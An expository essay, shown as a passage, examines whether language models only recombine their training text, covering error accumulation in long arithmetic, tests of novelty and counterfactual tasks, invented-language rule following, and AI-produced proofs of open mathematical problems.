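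To find how the variance *v* grows with the task, suppose each of the *c* tokens contributes a small error. These errors may push in the same direction, because the tokens are all drawn from a small set, such as the ten digits, and the model processes every one with the same slightly wrong parameters. The total error would then grow in proportion to *c* and its variance in proportion to c², so v = σ²c² for some constant σ. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the variance would grow only in proportion to *c*. With v = σ²c², defining r = qσ²/τ² turns τ²/(2v) into q/(2rc²), which gives the formula.

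The product rc² is the average squared length of the error vector, divided by τ². So r measures how noisy the model is per unit of task size. At c = 1/√r, a typical error is about as large as the threshold τ.

### A sudden fall without a change of method

With q = 2, the formula simplifies to

a(c) = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table uses r = 0.0001 and compares the result with what independent errors at a constant rate would give. That rate is chosen so that the two results agree at c = 100.

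| Task size *c* | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

Independent errors reduce accuracy from the beginning, but in the formula accuracy stays almost perfect and then drops steeply. This is because the model still chooses the right token when an error is below the threshold, so the next step starts from a correct digit. Someone who tested this model only at sizes 50 and 200 would see it go from near-perfect to mostly wrong, although its method had not changed. The collapse of the reasoning models in Apple's puzzles could have happened this way.

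On very large tasks the formula declines more slowly than independent errors do. When *x* is small, e⁻ᵗ is close to 1 throughout the integral, so γ(s, x) is approximately xˢ/s. Substituting s = q/2 and x = q/(2rc²) gives

a(c) ≈ (q/(2rc²))^(q/2) / Γ(q/2 + 1)

The size *c* appears here as (c⁻²)^(q/2), so accuracy falls in proportion to c^(−q). In the example, doubling the size of a large task should divide accuracy by about four, and accuracy does fall from 6.1% at 400 to 1.6% at 800. The main text of the paper gives an exponent twice as large, which would divide accuracy by 16. This appears to be a misprint, because the expansion in the paper's appendix agrees with c^(−q).

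### Eight tasks and one failure

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with thinking switched on. The eight tasks were reversing a list, repeatedly multiplying and adding small numbers, choosing non-adjacent list items with the highest sum, solving the Tower of Hanoi, plain addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplying 7,869 by increasingly long numbers. Two of these tasks come from experiments by Dziri and colleagues.

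For the Tower of Hanoi, they kept the number of disks at ten and asked for the first *c* moves, so the work grew one move at a time instead of roughly doubling with each extra disk. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not help, and they explained how to find each move. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* increased, and the decline followed the formula.

The next table gives 1/√r for six of the tasks, calculated from the fitted values of *r*. At that size, accuracy on the fitted curves is between 56% and 73%.

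| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (items) | 61 | 66 | 141 |
| Tower of Hanoi (moves) | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Plain addition (digits) | 16 | 16 | no usable fit |
| Addition by a prescribed method (digits) | 24 | 32 | 21 |
| Binary addition (digits) | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Multiplying by 7,869 (digits) | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected the model used different methods for different lengths. To test this, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and prescribed every step. To add 123 and 4,567, for example, the model had to split both numbers into digits, reverse them, and pair them as (3, 7), (2, 6), (1, 5) and (0, 4). Then it had to add each pair to get 10, 8, 6 and 4, carry the 1 to get 0, 9, 6 and 4,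 and reverse the result to get 4,690. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy followed the formula.

The recovery supports their suspicion, though they didn't examine the model's working to see which methods it had used. The results from the other two models also support it. Those models' accuracy on plain addition already fitted the formula, yet the prescribed method let them add longer numbers, twice as long for DeepSeek R1. So they could carry out a better procedure than the one they used when no method was prescribed.

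Another prompt tested whether the errors come from attention to the wrong digits. It told Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each digit with a power of *x* for its place, multiply the numbers as polynomials, and convert the result back. The corresponding size for multiplication rose from 7 digits to 16, and Flash did better than Pro had with the ordinary prompt. McLeish and colleagues had improved addition in small transformers in much the same way, by marking each digit's place. Such labels would be of little use to a model that had no procedure for combining the digits.

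The good fits are less impressive as evidence for the theory behind them, because two adjustable numbers are enough to match many curves that start flat and then drop. The version in which errors are independent across tokens, and the variance grows only in proportion to *c*, fits about equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer the other version because it gives values of *q* that they can interpret as the number of plausible wrong tokens. But in binary addition, where each digit has only one wrong alternative, the fitted values of *q* range from 5.2 to 9.5.

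They also report that a constant, independent chance of error per token does not fit their data well, whereas Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors look largely independent. Both findings can be true, because Bie and colleagues looked at one kind of error in sums with a fixed number of close carries, and the error rate per carry could still rise as the numbers get longer.

### Following a plan for thousands of steps

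If long tasks fail because of small errors, models should also fail when someone else has done all the planning. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out any thinking.

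All but the smallest models were almost perfect in the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models also became less accurate at individual steps as the runs went on, even though an old mistake did not automatically make later steps wrong. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had.

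To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with a mix of right and wrong ones. With only right answers in the history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. All the models, including the larger ones, made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers. The training task is a likely cause, because a text full of mistakes tends to continue with more of them. This result gives some support to the recombination claim, since the style of the preceding text affected a calculation that should not have depended on it.

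The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. That may be because reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct answers instead of likely text. It may also be because they worked out each turn from scratch, since their written thinking did not refer back to earlier answers.

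In the last experiment, each model received many words at once and had to return the total. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six. The table shows how many steps each of four reasoning models could handle while getting at least 80% of totals right. The last column gives the constant error rate that would produce this result if errors were independent.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied errors |
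|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

A small improvement in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. So a large jump in the length of sums a model can do may reflect only a small improvement in its accuracy per step.

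GPT-5 could therefore keep a running total through some 2,000 additions, yet it often failed to add two numbers with fewer than 100 digits. The prompt that asked for just the answer may explain part of the difference. It may also matter that the words on the list differ from one another, while a long number repeats the same ten digits, which makes it easy to lose one's place. That would fit both the misalignment errors and the benefit of labelling the digits.

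### Slips, changing methods or surface matching

Surface matching is a poor explanation for most of these errors. A model that estimated long sums from similar ones in its training text would get the middle digits wrong more or less at random. But around nine in ten of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contain a specific mistake in placing the digits or passing on a carry, though more than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither type. Surface matching explains runaway answers better, because a model that writes thousands of digits too many seems to be continuing a pattern.

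Distinguishing random slips from a slightly wrong rule is harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models additions and multiplications with up to ten digits and let them try each problem 32 times. Suppose one model has an even chance on every problem, while another always solves the same half and never the rest. Both would get about half the problems right at the first attempt, but after 32 attempts the first would almost certainly have solved every problem at least once, while the second would still be at 50%. Liu and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy at the first attempt could differ greatly after repeated attempts. Some failures therefore persist and others do not, and a single accuracy figure is not enough to distinguish them.

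Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. Wen and colleagues corrected about 30% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits using only information in its own activations, so the model had often computed the information for the right digit but written a wrong one. This explanation did not fit the multiplication errors that Bolton and colleagues studied.

The models of 2025 probably did calculate, but with imprecise methods, and at least one model seems to have changed its method with the length of the numbers. "Slips in a procedure" describes their behaviour well when the prompt prescribed the procedure, but it is too generous for sums they did in their own way, because nobody has shown that they had a single correct procedure to slip from.

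### Should a rule need luck?

Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have not found a reliable way to add and instead fall back on "error-prone strategies". Ni similarly counts failure on long numbers as a lack of "procedural grounding", by which Ni means the ability to carry out a procedure correctly even on inputs longer than those in training.

These verdicts rest on an objection that a formula for accumulated error can't answer. Addition takes 200 facts and one rule for passing on the carry, and a system that has learned the rule should apply it reliably. If it still makes mistakes, it could check its work, as a careful person would, or use a safer method. Gemini 2.5 Pro could follow a step-by-step method when told to, but apparently did not use it consistently on its own. Even GPT-6.1 Sol had thousands of tokens left when it gave its three wrong answers, and nothing in those answers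 marked them as less certain than the others.

This is a strong argument that the models lack a sense of when their own work needs checking, which people with the same knowledge usually have. As an argument that the models don't know the rule, it has become weaker with each generation. A model that makes one mistake in 8,700 columns is hardly getting the rest right by luck, and few people could add 1,000-digit numbers by hand as accurately. The argument also doesn't show that the models recombine remembered text, because a system that calculates can make mistakes too.

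Critics could still insist that knowing a rule means never getting it wrong, as a calculator never does. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can guarantee this for a system that reads its own earlier steps, as a model does when it writes a chain of thought. Some possible system will always pass every test in the set and fail on a longer problem. In Sketchpad, a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, reads only three cells of a worksheet at a time and keeps no memory between steps. This limits it to 242 possible views for addition and 2,446 for all the operations it learned. It gets every one of them right, which guarantees correct answers for problems of any length as long as the surrounding program works properly.

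An ordinary program lays out the numbers and moves the view from column to column, so the model doesn't have to locate the right digits among hundreds of similar ones. The original model passed only 12 of the 2,446 views, so it needed extra training to learn the individual steps. With the program and this training, the model solved all 220 problems, compared with 23 on its own.

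## Tests of copying and of rules absent from training text

The sums and puzzles so far all had one right answer, but the recombination claim, taken literally, applies to everything a model writes. Anyone who has a model's training text can test the claim by searching that text for the model's output.

### How much of the output is in the training text

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues introduced the usual way of measuring this in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2023), together with a set of tools called RAVEN. They counted n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, and calculated

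novelty(n) = (n-grams in the output that never occur in the training text) / (all n-grams in the output)

People reuse common phrases too, so the baseline was human writing that the models had not trained on. The models, the largest of which was GPT-2, reused short combinations of words more than people did. Longer stretches of their text were at least as novel as human writing, although in some cases a model copied over 1,000 words in a row.

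A search for exact words misses paraphrases. In October 2025, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared content instead. They used a neural network φ that turns a passage into a vector, so that passages with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The novelty of an output *y* is its distance from the closest passage *d* in the training text *C*:

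novelty(y) = min over d in C of (1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)))

They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training text, in versions with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. A fast search first found the 100 passages most similar to each output. A more precise program then cut the output into chunks of 50 to 500 tokens and scored the best match for each chunk. They divided these scores by the median score of human text not in the training data. A score of 1 means the model's text is as close to the training text as new human writing is, and a higher score means it is closer.

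For open-ended writing, the human baseline was 1,210 documents from Reddit and scientific papers. When the models continued the first 1,000 tokens of these documents, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Without an opening to continue, both models wrote text closer to their training data, especially in short chunks.

The other findings come mainly from questions with known answers. Davydov and colleagues counted only correct replies to these questions, because nonsense would also count as novel. The larger SmolLM2 models stayed closer to the training text than the smaller ones, but the SmolLM models showed no clear difference by size. Models given further training on instructions and good replies, called instruction tuning, produced more novel answers than models without it.

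Both findings need some caution. The small SmolLM2 without instruction tuning solved 40 of the mathematics problems and the large one solved 394, so the comparison by size partly compares different problems. The filter for correct answers was also imperfect. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, one model replied that it is not harmful, an answer that scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned version warned that gum can block the digestive system, which scored 0.51. The study counts both as correct, but the reference answer is that gum passes through the digestive system, so the warning, which is the more novel answer, looks like a mistake.

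### Why new text doesn't refute recombination

A program could choose each word only from words that followed the previous two somewhere in its training text. Every run of three words it wrote would be copied, but nearly every run of ten would be new. It would do well on a test of long n-grams even though it only recombines its training text. New sentences refute the idea that models play back whole passages, but Mitchell denies having meant that, and Bender's "remix" doesn't imply it.

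New wording is also easy to produce. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) built a token-selection procedure that favours less probable tokens when no token is much more probable than the rest. The procedure roughly doubled the share of four-token sequences absent from the training text of the model OLMo 2 and cut verbatim blocks to a quarter, but made no detectable difference to the ideas in the text. Ono Filho also cites a study by Saakyan and colleagues in which experts did not rate about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty as creative.

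Copied text is equally weak evidence that a model can only recombine its training text. "12 + 7 = 19" is certainly in the training text, but a calculator would produce it too. The SmolLM models' correct solutions to mathematics problems were closer to the training text than their answers to other questions. Davydov and colleagues attribute this to there being few ways to write out a correct solution. A measure of similar content can't distinguish a model that reproduces a memorized solution from one that applies the same method to new numbers. A match of 1,000 words is stronger evidence of copying, because nobody could arrive at the same passage by working something out, but it is evidence only about that passage.

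New, correct text would count against recombination if guessing or following a familiar pattern would have produced something else. Long sums meet this condition, as do tasks in which someone has changed a rule.

### Addition in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) kept two-digit addition but changed the number base. Base 9 has no digit 9, and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. In 35 + 48, the last digits add up to thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so the last digit of the answer is 4 and the 1 is carried. The first digit is then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84. Anyone who adds in base 10 instead will get 83.

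Addition in base 9 works as it does in base 10, except that a column carries at 9 instead of 10. A model that has learned addition in general should therefore do about equally well in both bases, while one that has learned only ordinary sums should do much worse in base 9. Wu and colleagues tested early-2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 1,000 sums in each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. Accuracy was much lower in the unusual bases, in some cases falling from near-perfect to near-zero.

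To check whether the models had understood the instruction, the group asked them which number comes next, for example after 38 in base 9 (the answer is 40). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the sums. The weaker models sometimes failed, so their scores are harder to interpret. Adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt narrowed GPT-4's gap but did not close it, and the last few examples helped little.

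The comparison was slightly unfair. The group left out sums with the same digits in both bases, such as 23 + 14 = 37, so every base-9 problem required a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 require none. But a model that is nearly perfect in base 10 can evidently carry, so the extra carries explain little of the difference.

All four models did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Adding in base 9 is hardly more difficult than in base 8, so the models probably did better in base 8 because people write about it more often. The same explanation fits GPT-4's ability to decode ciphers with common shifts but not rare ones. Its procedures seem to have depended on the versions of a task in its training text.

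As the numbers grew to three and four digits, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. Wu and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, since a model that has stored the answers shouldn't do worse on harder sums. Memorisation seems unlikely for four-digit numbers, which form 81 million pairs. The same pattern would appear if the model worked out the sums but made more errors per column in the other bases. If a model gets 99% of columns right in base 10 and 80% in base 9, its accuracy falls from 98% to 96% between two and four digits in base 10, but from 64% to 41% in base 9.

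The group altered ten other tasks. In chess, for example, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether an opening was legal. Half of the 400 openings were legal only in the normal game and half only in the altered one, so a model that ignored the swap would get every answer wrong. Scores were consistently lower on the altered tasks, but in most of them the models still did better than chance. Models that were good at the normal version of a task also tended to be good at the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can do some reasoning and some reciting. They expect that people would also do worse in unfamiliar conditions when short of time, but could succeed with enough time.

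Reasoning models get time to work through a problem by writing out steps. In McCoy and colleagues' tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks. The base-9 results, which are good evidence about the models of early 2023, are therefore poor evidence about current ones.

### School problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a milder change in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and scores varied from one version of the test to the next. GPT-4o's average score fell by less than one percentage point. Zimmerman and colleagues cite this work as a reason to doubt that high benchmark scores always reflect the ability a benchmark is meant to measure.

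Chance alone can produce considerable variation between versions of the test. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Over 50 versions, scores between about 83% and 97% would be normal. The score on the 100 original questions is just as uncertain, so a single model's average has to drop by about six points before the difference clearly exceeds chance. Many models' scores dropped, which is harder to attribute to chance, but they would all drop together if the original numbers happened to be easier to calculate with than their replacements.

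This objection doesn't remove the finding entirely. A model that could solve the same 90 out of 100 questions with any numbers would score 90% every time. If the score varies as much as chance would predict, changing the numbers often changes whether the model gets a question right. This could mean that the model matches questions to ones it has seen, or that it understands them but sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes, as the models in the addition experiments did.

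In a harder variant, the Apple group added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The drops here were far too large for chance, about 65 points for the worst model. Even o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored below 80%. School problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so using every number nearly always works, and these models did so even when it was wrong. A pupil might make the same mistake, reasonably assuming that the teacher mentioned the small kiwis for a purpose. The result shows that the models relied on this pattern, but it doesn't rule out that they had other methods too.

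### Languages invented for the test

Tests that change the number base or use new numbers still give the model a familiar task. In autumn 2026, Zimmerman and colleagues tried to remove more of the familiar material by describing the rules of invented languages and asking models to write in them. They were testing the "strong" stochastic parrot hypothesis, which holds that surface patterns explain what a model writes. They reasoned that a model must be using the content of an instruction if it produces the requested text even though those patterns make that text improbable.

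The models tested were GPT-4o, OLMo 2 32B, a Llama 3 70B model without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 32B with and without its "thinking" mode. Each of these five setups produced 50 independent outputs per rule. Nearly every rule was worded three ways. The prompts contained no example outputs, although one prompt included a single finished word of the target language.

The tasks belonged to three families:

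- **Stories.** The prompt lists letter pairs that are rare in English, such as QJ and VX. In one version, the pairs are the building blocks of a new language and the model has to write a story in it. In another, the prompt gives the same list but asks for a story in English. A model that merely echoes its prompt should use the pairs equally often in both.
- **Double verbs.** Every clause gets an extra, irrelevant verb with the ending *-qw*. A second version of the rule adds that the extra verb should seem random and should not be related to the main one.
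- **Translation.** The model translates two short sentences under some 15 to 17 rules, and the researchers compare the result with an answer key.

One translation task uses an invented code of digits and punctuation, in which "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes 354075608095!-. "Her" is 354, because 3 is a pronoun, 5 makes a word female and 4 makes a pronoun possessive. "Mother's" is 756, because 7 is a male parent, 5 makes it female and 6 makes words other than pronouns possessive. "Cat" is 8. "Was happy" is 95!, because 9 means "be", 5 also marks the past tense and an exclamation mark shows a good feeling. A 0 separates words, and a dash ends the sentence. The prompt writes every digit as a word, so the model can't copy the digits from it.

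The table gives median results. The letter-pair columns show the share of the output's letter pairs that came from the list. Similarity between the two verbs, and between the translation and the answer key, is 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | Rare pairs in the English story | Rare pairs in the invented language | Verb similarity, first rule | Verb similarity, second rule | Match with the digit code |
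|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking | 2.1% | 63% | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 57% | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3, no thinking | 4.2% | 40% | 0.90 | 0.22 | at most 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.6% | 71% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0.04% | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0 |

### How strong the evidence is

In four of the five settings, the stories differed depending on whether the model was told to use the letter pairs or only shown them. But nobody could check whether the strings of rare letters told a story, because the language has no dictionary. A model could therefore do well by stringing together pairs from the list.

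The verbs are better evidence. The first rule called for an irrelevant verb, but the models mostly added one very close in meaning to the main verb. When the instruction required an unrelated verb, similarity dropped sharply in every model. The models often made mistakes with the ending. GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", which adds a suitably random verb, "sleep", but puts the ending "qw" on "loved" instead.

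In the translation task that used letters, all five settings came closer to the answer key than random strings did. Random strings are easy to beat here because the sentences to be translated share the name "Mary" and the verb roots with the correct answers, so even a model that copied the sentences unchanged would beat them.

The digit code has no such overlap, and Qwen3 with thinking sometimes got it exactly right. The full answer has 26 characters, so even someone who knew which 11 symbols to use would have less than one chance in 10²⁷ of guessing it. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight collections of training text, the largest with 4.6 trillion tokens, for 19 key phrases and answers. They found only a paraphrase of one instruction, in unrelated passages about embroidery files and email links.

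They then used the same collections to test something close to a literal parrot, a program that finds the longest match for the preceding text and predicts whatever followed that match. It predicted a token from the correct answer in only one of 12 trials, and that token was in the wrong place. A few exact answers from Qwen3 are therefore enough to refute the literal hypothesis, at least for that model.

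The strength of the evidence depends on the model. It was weakest for Llama, the closest of the models to a system trained only to predict text. Llama's use of the rare letter pairs did not differ significantly between the two kinds of story, and it sometimes repeated the instructions many times or drifted into what looked like a grading rubric or the acknowledgements of a research paper. The best results came from a model with further training in writing out its reasoning. A critic could accept those results and still hold that next-token prediction alone produces something much more like a parrot.

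Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some models sometimes follow such rules. They say that their results don't demonstrate reasoning or humanlike understanding, and that outputs alone aren't enough to determine how a model represents a rule. They tested few models, cleaned many of the outputs themselves, and mistakenly used two identical wordings for one story prompt. They also can't completely rule out earlier exposure to the rules, because ChatGPT seemed to recall part of one weeks after a pilot test. In any case, the results don't affect the claim about meaning, because a model that replaces "cat" with 8 has connected one symbol to another, which Bender and Koller's octopus could in principle do.

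### When pattern matching stops being testable

A defender of the parrot hypothesis could reply that the digit code is only a more abstract pattern. Training text is full of ciphers, glossaries and programming tutorials that define a symbol and then use it. A model could learn from these to write X in place of Y after a text defines X as standing for Y. Learning this statistical regularity would produce much of what Qwen3 did.

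But the pattern works for any X and any Y, including pairs that no one has ever put together. A pattern with slots that accept anything is what people ordinarily call a rule. School addition is also such a pattern, with slots for the digits. Someone who extends "pattern matching" this far can no longer claim that models can't learn general rules. Zimmerman and colleagues concede that, with this broader meaning, everything in their study would count as pattern matching.

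Whether the hypothesis can still be tested depends on what it rules out.

| What models are supposed to do | What this rules out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat passages they have read | Long stretches of new text | False in general, though models sometimes copy long passages |
| Continue with whatever followed the same words in the training text | Correct answers that a search of the text doesn't predict | False for Qwen3's exact translations |
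| Follow procedures tied to familiar content | Equal accuracy on common and rare versions of a task | Largely true of GPT-4, much less true of o1 |
| Match patterns at some level of abstraction | Nothing | No result could count against it |

The version about familiar content is the most useful one to argue about. It made a risky prediction about base 9 that held for the models of 2023, and it can be tested again on every new model. It also allows for degrees, so a critic only has to show that a model has fewer general procedures than its scores on common tasks suggest, not that it has none.

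Zimmerman and colleagues count the lower scores on harder rules as evidence that models use the content of instructions, because complicated content should then be harder to handle. But they also found that tokenizers tended to break the correct answers into smaller pieces when the rules were harder, a sign that those answers look less like ordinary text. An explanation based on surface statistics would therefore predict the lower scores too. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the rules equally complicated and change only how familiar the material is, as Wu and colleagues did when they compared base 8 with base 9.

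## AI proofs of open mathematical problems

Open problems in mathematics seem to offer a simpler test than invented languages. If nobody has proved a conjecture, the training text can't contain a proof, so a model that only recombines that text should be unable to find one. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about it in a blog post ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Many people took the title literally and complained that he was belittling the models.

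How much such a proof counts against the recombination claim depends on what it contains. One other result from the same autumn relies on a construction that looked alien to a specialist, while another carries out a plan that people had already developed.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

On October 6 OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by an internal model. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot formulated in 2002. The Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* explains that the conjecture concerns the problem of colouring the points of a network with *k* colours. Each link has a rule that, for any colour at either end, allows exactly one colour at the other.

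Suppose the colours are 0, 1 and 2, and that 0 follows 2. The colours of points A, B and C have three rules: B comes one after A, C comes one after B, and C equals A. If A is 0, then B must be 1 and C must be 2, which breaks the last rule. The same happens if A is 1 or 2, so the best colouring satisfies two of the three rules.

It is easy to find out whether some colouring satisfies every rule. Once one point in a connected network has a colour, the rules determine all the others, so *k* attempts are enough. The problem becomes hard when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. The conjecture states that for any small fractions ε and δ there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish

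- networks in which some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules, from
- networks in which no colouring satisfies more than δ of them.

For example, if ε and δ are both 1%, the task is to distinguish networks that are 99% solvable from networks that are at most 1% solvable. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for this problem would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts think no such method exists.

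The theorem matters because it sets limits on approximation. In the Max-Cut problem, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.9% of the best possible number, and the theorem implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that it has similar consequences for a range of optimisation problems.

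Hardness proofs of this kind usually replace each colour with a codeword, a long string of zeros and ones. A standard choice is the long code, in which the codeword for colour *i* lists the *i*-th digit of every possible string of *k* zeros and ones, one for each colour. With two colours, the strings are 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the codewords are 0011 and 0101. A noise test picks one of the *k*-digit strings, changes a few of its digits at random, and checks whether the codeword has the same entry for the original and changed strings. A valid codeword usually passes because each entry depends on only one digit of its string.

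The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz read the paper on the evening it appeared and texted her first impressions to Aaronson, her husband. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively, and that this code was neither the long code nor the known "short code". She thought a proof using a more natural code might still exist. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years, so few people were better placed to notice if the construction was already known.

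OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions. It doesn't show whether the proof is new, and Moshkovitz's opinion is better evidence on that question.

### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, because two coordinates, such as latitude and longitude, give a position on it. The four-dimensional sphere is the corresponding surface in five-dimensional space. Two spaces are topologically the same if some one-to-one matching of their points is continuous in both directions, and smoothly the same if some matching is smooth in both directions.

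GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³. It is smooth, and its inverse, the cube root, is continuous but not smooth at zero, where its graph is vertical. This rules out only one way of matching two copies of the number line. They are still smoothly equivalent, because each number can be matched with itself.

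According to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, every space that is topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same. In six papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing "exotic" spheres, which are topologically but not smoothly the same as the ordinary sphere.

To show that a sphere is exotic, mathematicians must rule out every possible smooth correspondence. They can't check each one, so they use an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two equivalent spaces. A simple invariant of surfaces is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. This is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 for a cube and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 for a square picture frame, so no continuous deformation turns one surface into the other.

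The main paper uses a much more elaborate invariant, based on a theory called Khovanov homology. Morrison (2026) was delighted, in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, because the proof follows a programme that Morrison had helped to develop. The proof relies on "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. A second proof works by counting monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from physics.

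Lean has checked the monopole proof, but not the lasagna proof. The checked theorem establishes that the conjecture is false, and one exotic sphere is enough to disprove it. As GeekRadar points out, the checked theorem doesn't cover the papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres.

### What the proofs imply for the recombination claim

On Morrison's account, the December disproof is recombination in one sense, since the model used existing tools to complete an existing plan. In May 2026 another OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called that result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field. A physics paper from September, *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), predicted that machine proofs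 would at first be novel mainly where progress requires combining many techniques and mastering many details.

But most human mathematics also combines known techniques. Grigori Perelman proved the original, three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by completing a programme that Richard Hamilton had begun, and mathematicians don't regard his proof as a mere rearrangement of Hamilton's work. If "recombining" includes assembling known steps into a new proof, the claim applies to nearly every mathematician as well as to these models.

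If the "stochastic parrot" claim means that models reuse surface patterns, the two results refute it for the models that produced them. Each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones, and wording is a poor guide to whether it does. Amateurs have written many false proofs of famous conjectures that use the right vocabulary. A model guided by what proofs usually look like should produce more of these, and Lean would reject them. The new code strengthens the case because no text described how it behaves under a noise test, so the model had to work that out.

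The achievement in these proofs, as in long sums, lies in choosing and connecting the steps. Surface patterns don't explain that, even if each step is a familiar move, as a defender of the "stochastic parrot" claim could argue.

The October paper is also the opposite of what one would expect from a parrot, which gets the wording right and is correct only by accident. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she considered it impossible to read without AI help, yet the proof was correct. She did notice that the paper dropped the names of earlier works and often cited irrelevant ones, which looks like parroting.

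### Search, training and proof checkers

Some critics reply that these systems are more than text predictors, because their developers also use reinforcement learning, long searches and proof checkers. If a checker rejects every invalid proof, perhaps the model only has to produce enough attempts for one to be valid.

The amount of computation makes this unlikely. A proof with 100 steps and only two plausible choices at each step has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible versions. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average October result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A checker can only reject bad steps, so the model must have been proposing good ones much of the time.

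In at least some cases, the formal check also came after the search. OpenAI had published ten earlier results in August. According to its description, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model first found the arguments, for a total of roughly $2,000 in tokens. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and it then translated each one into Lean.

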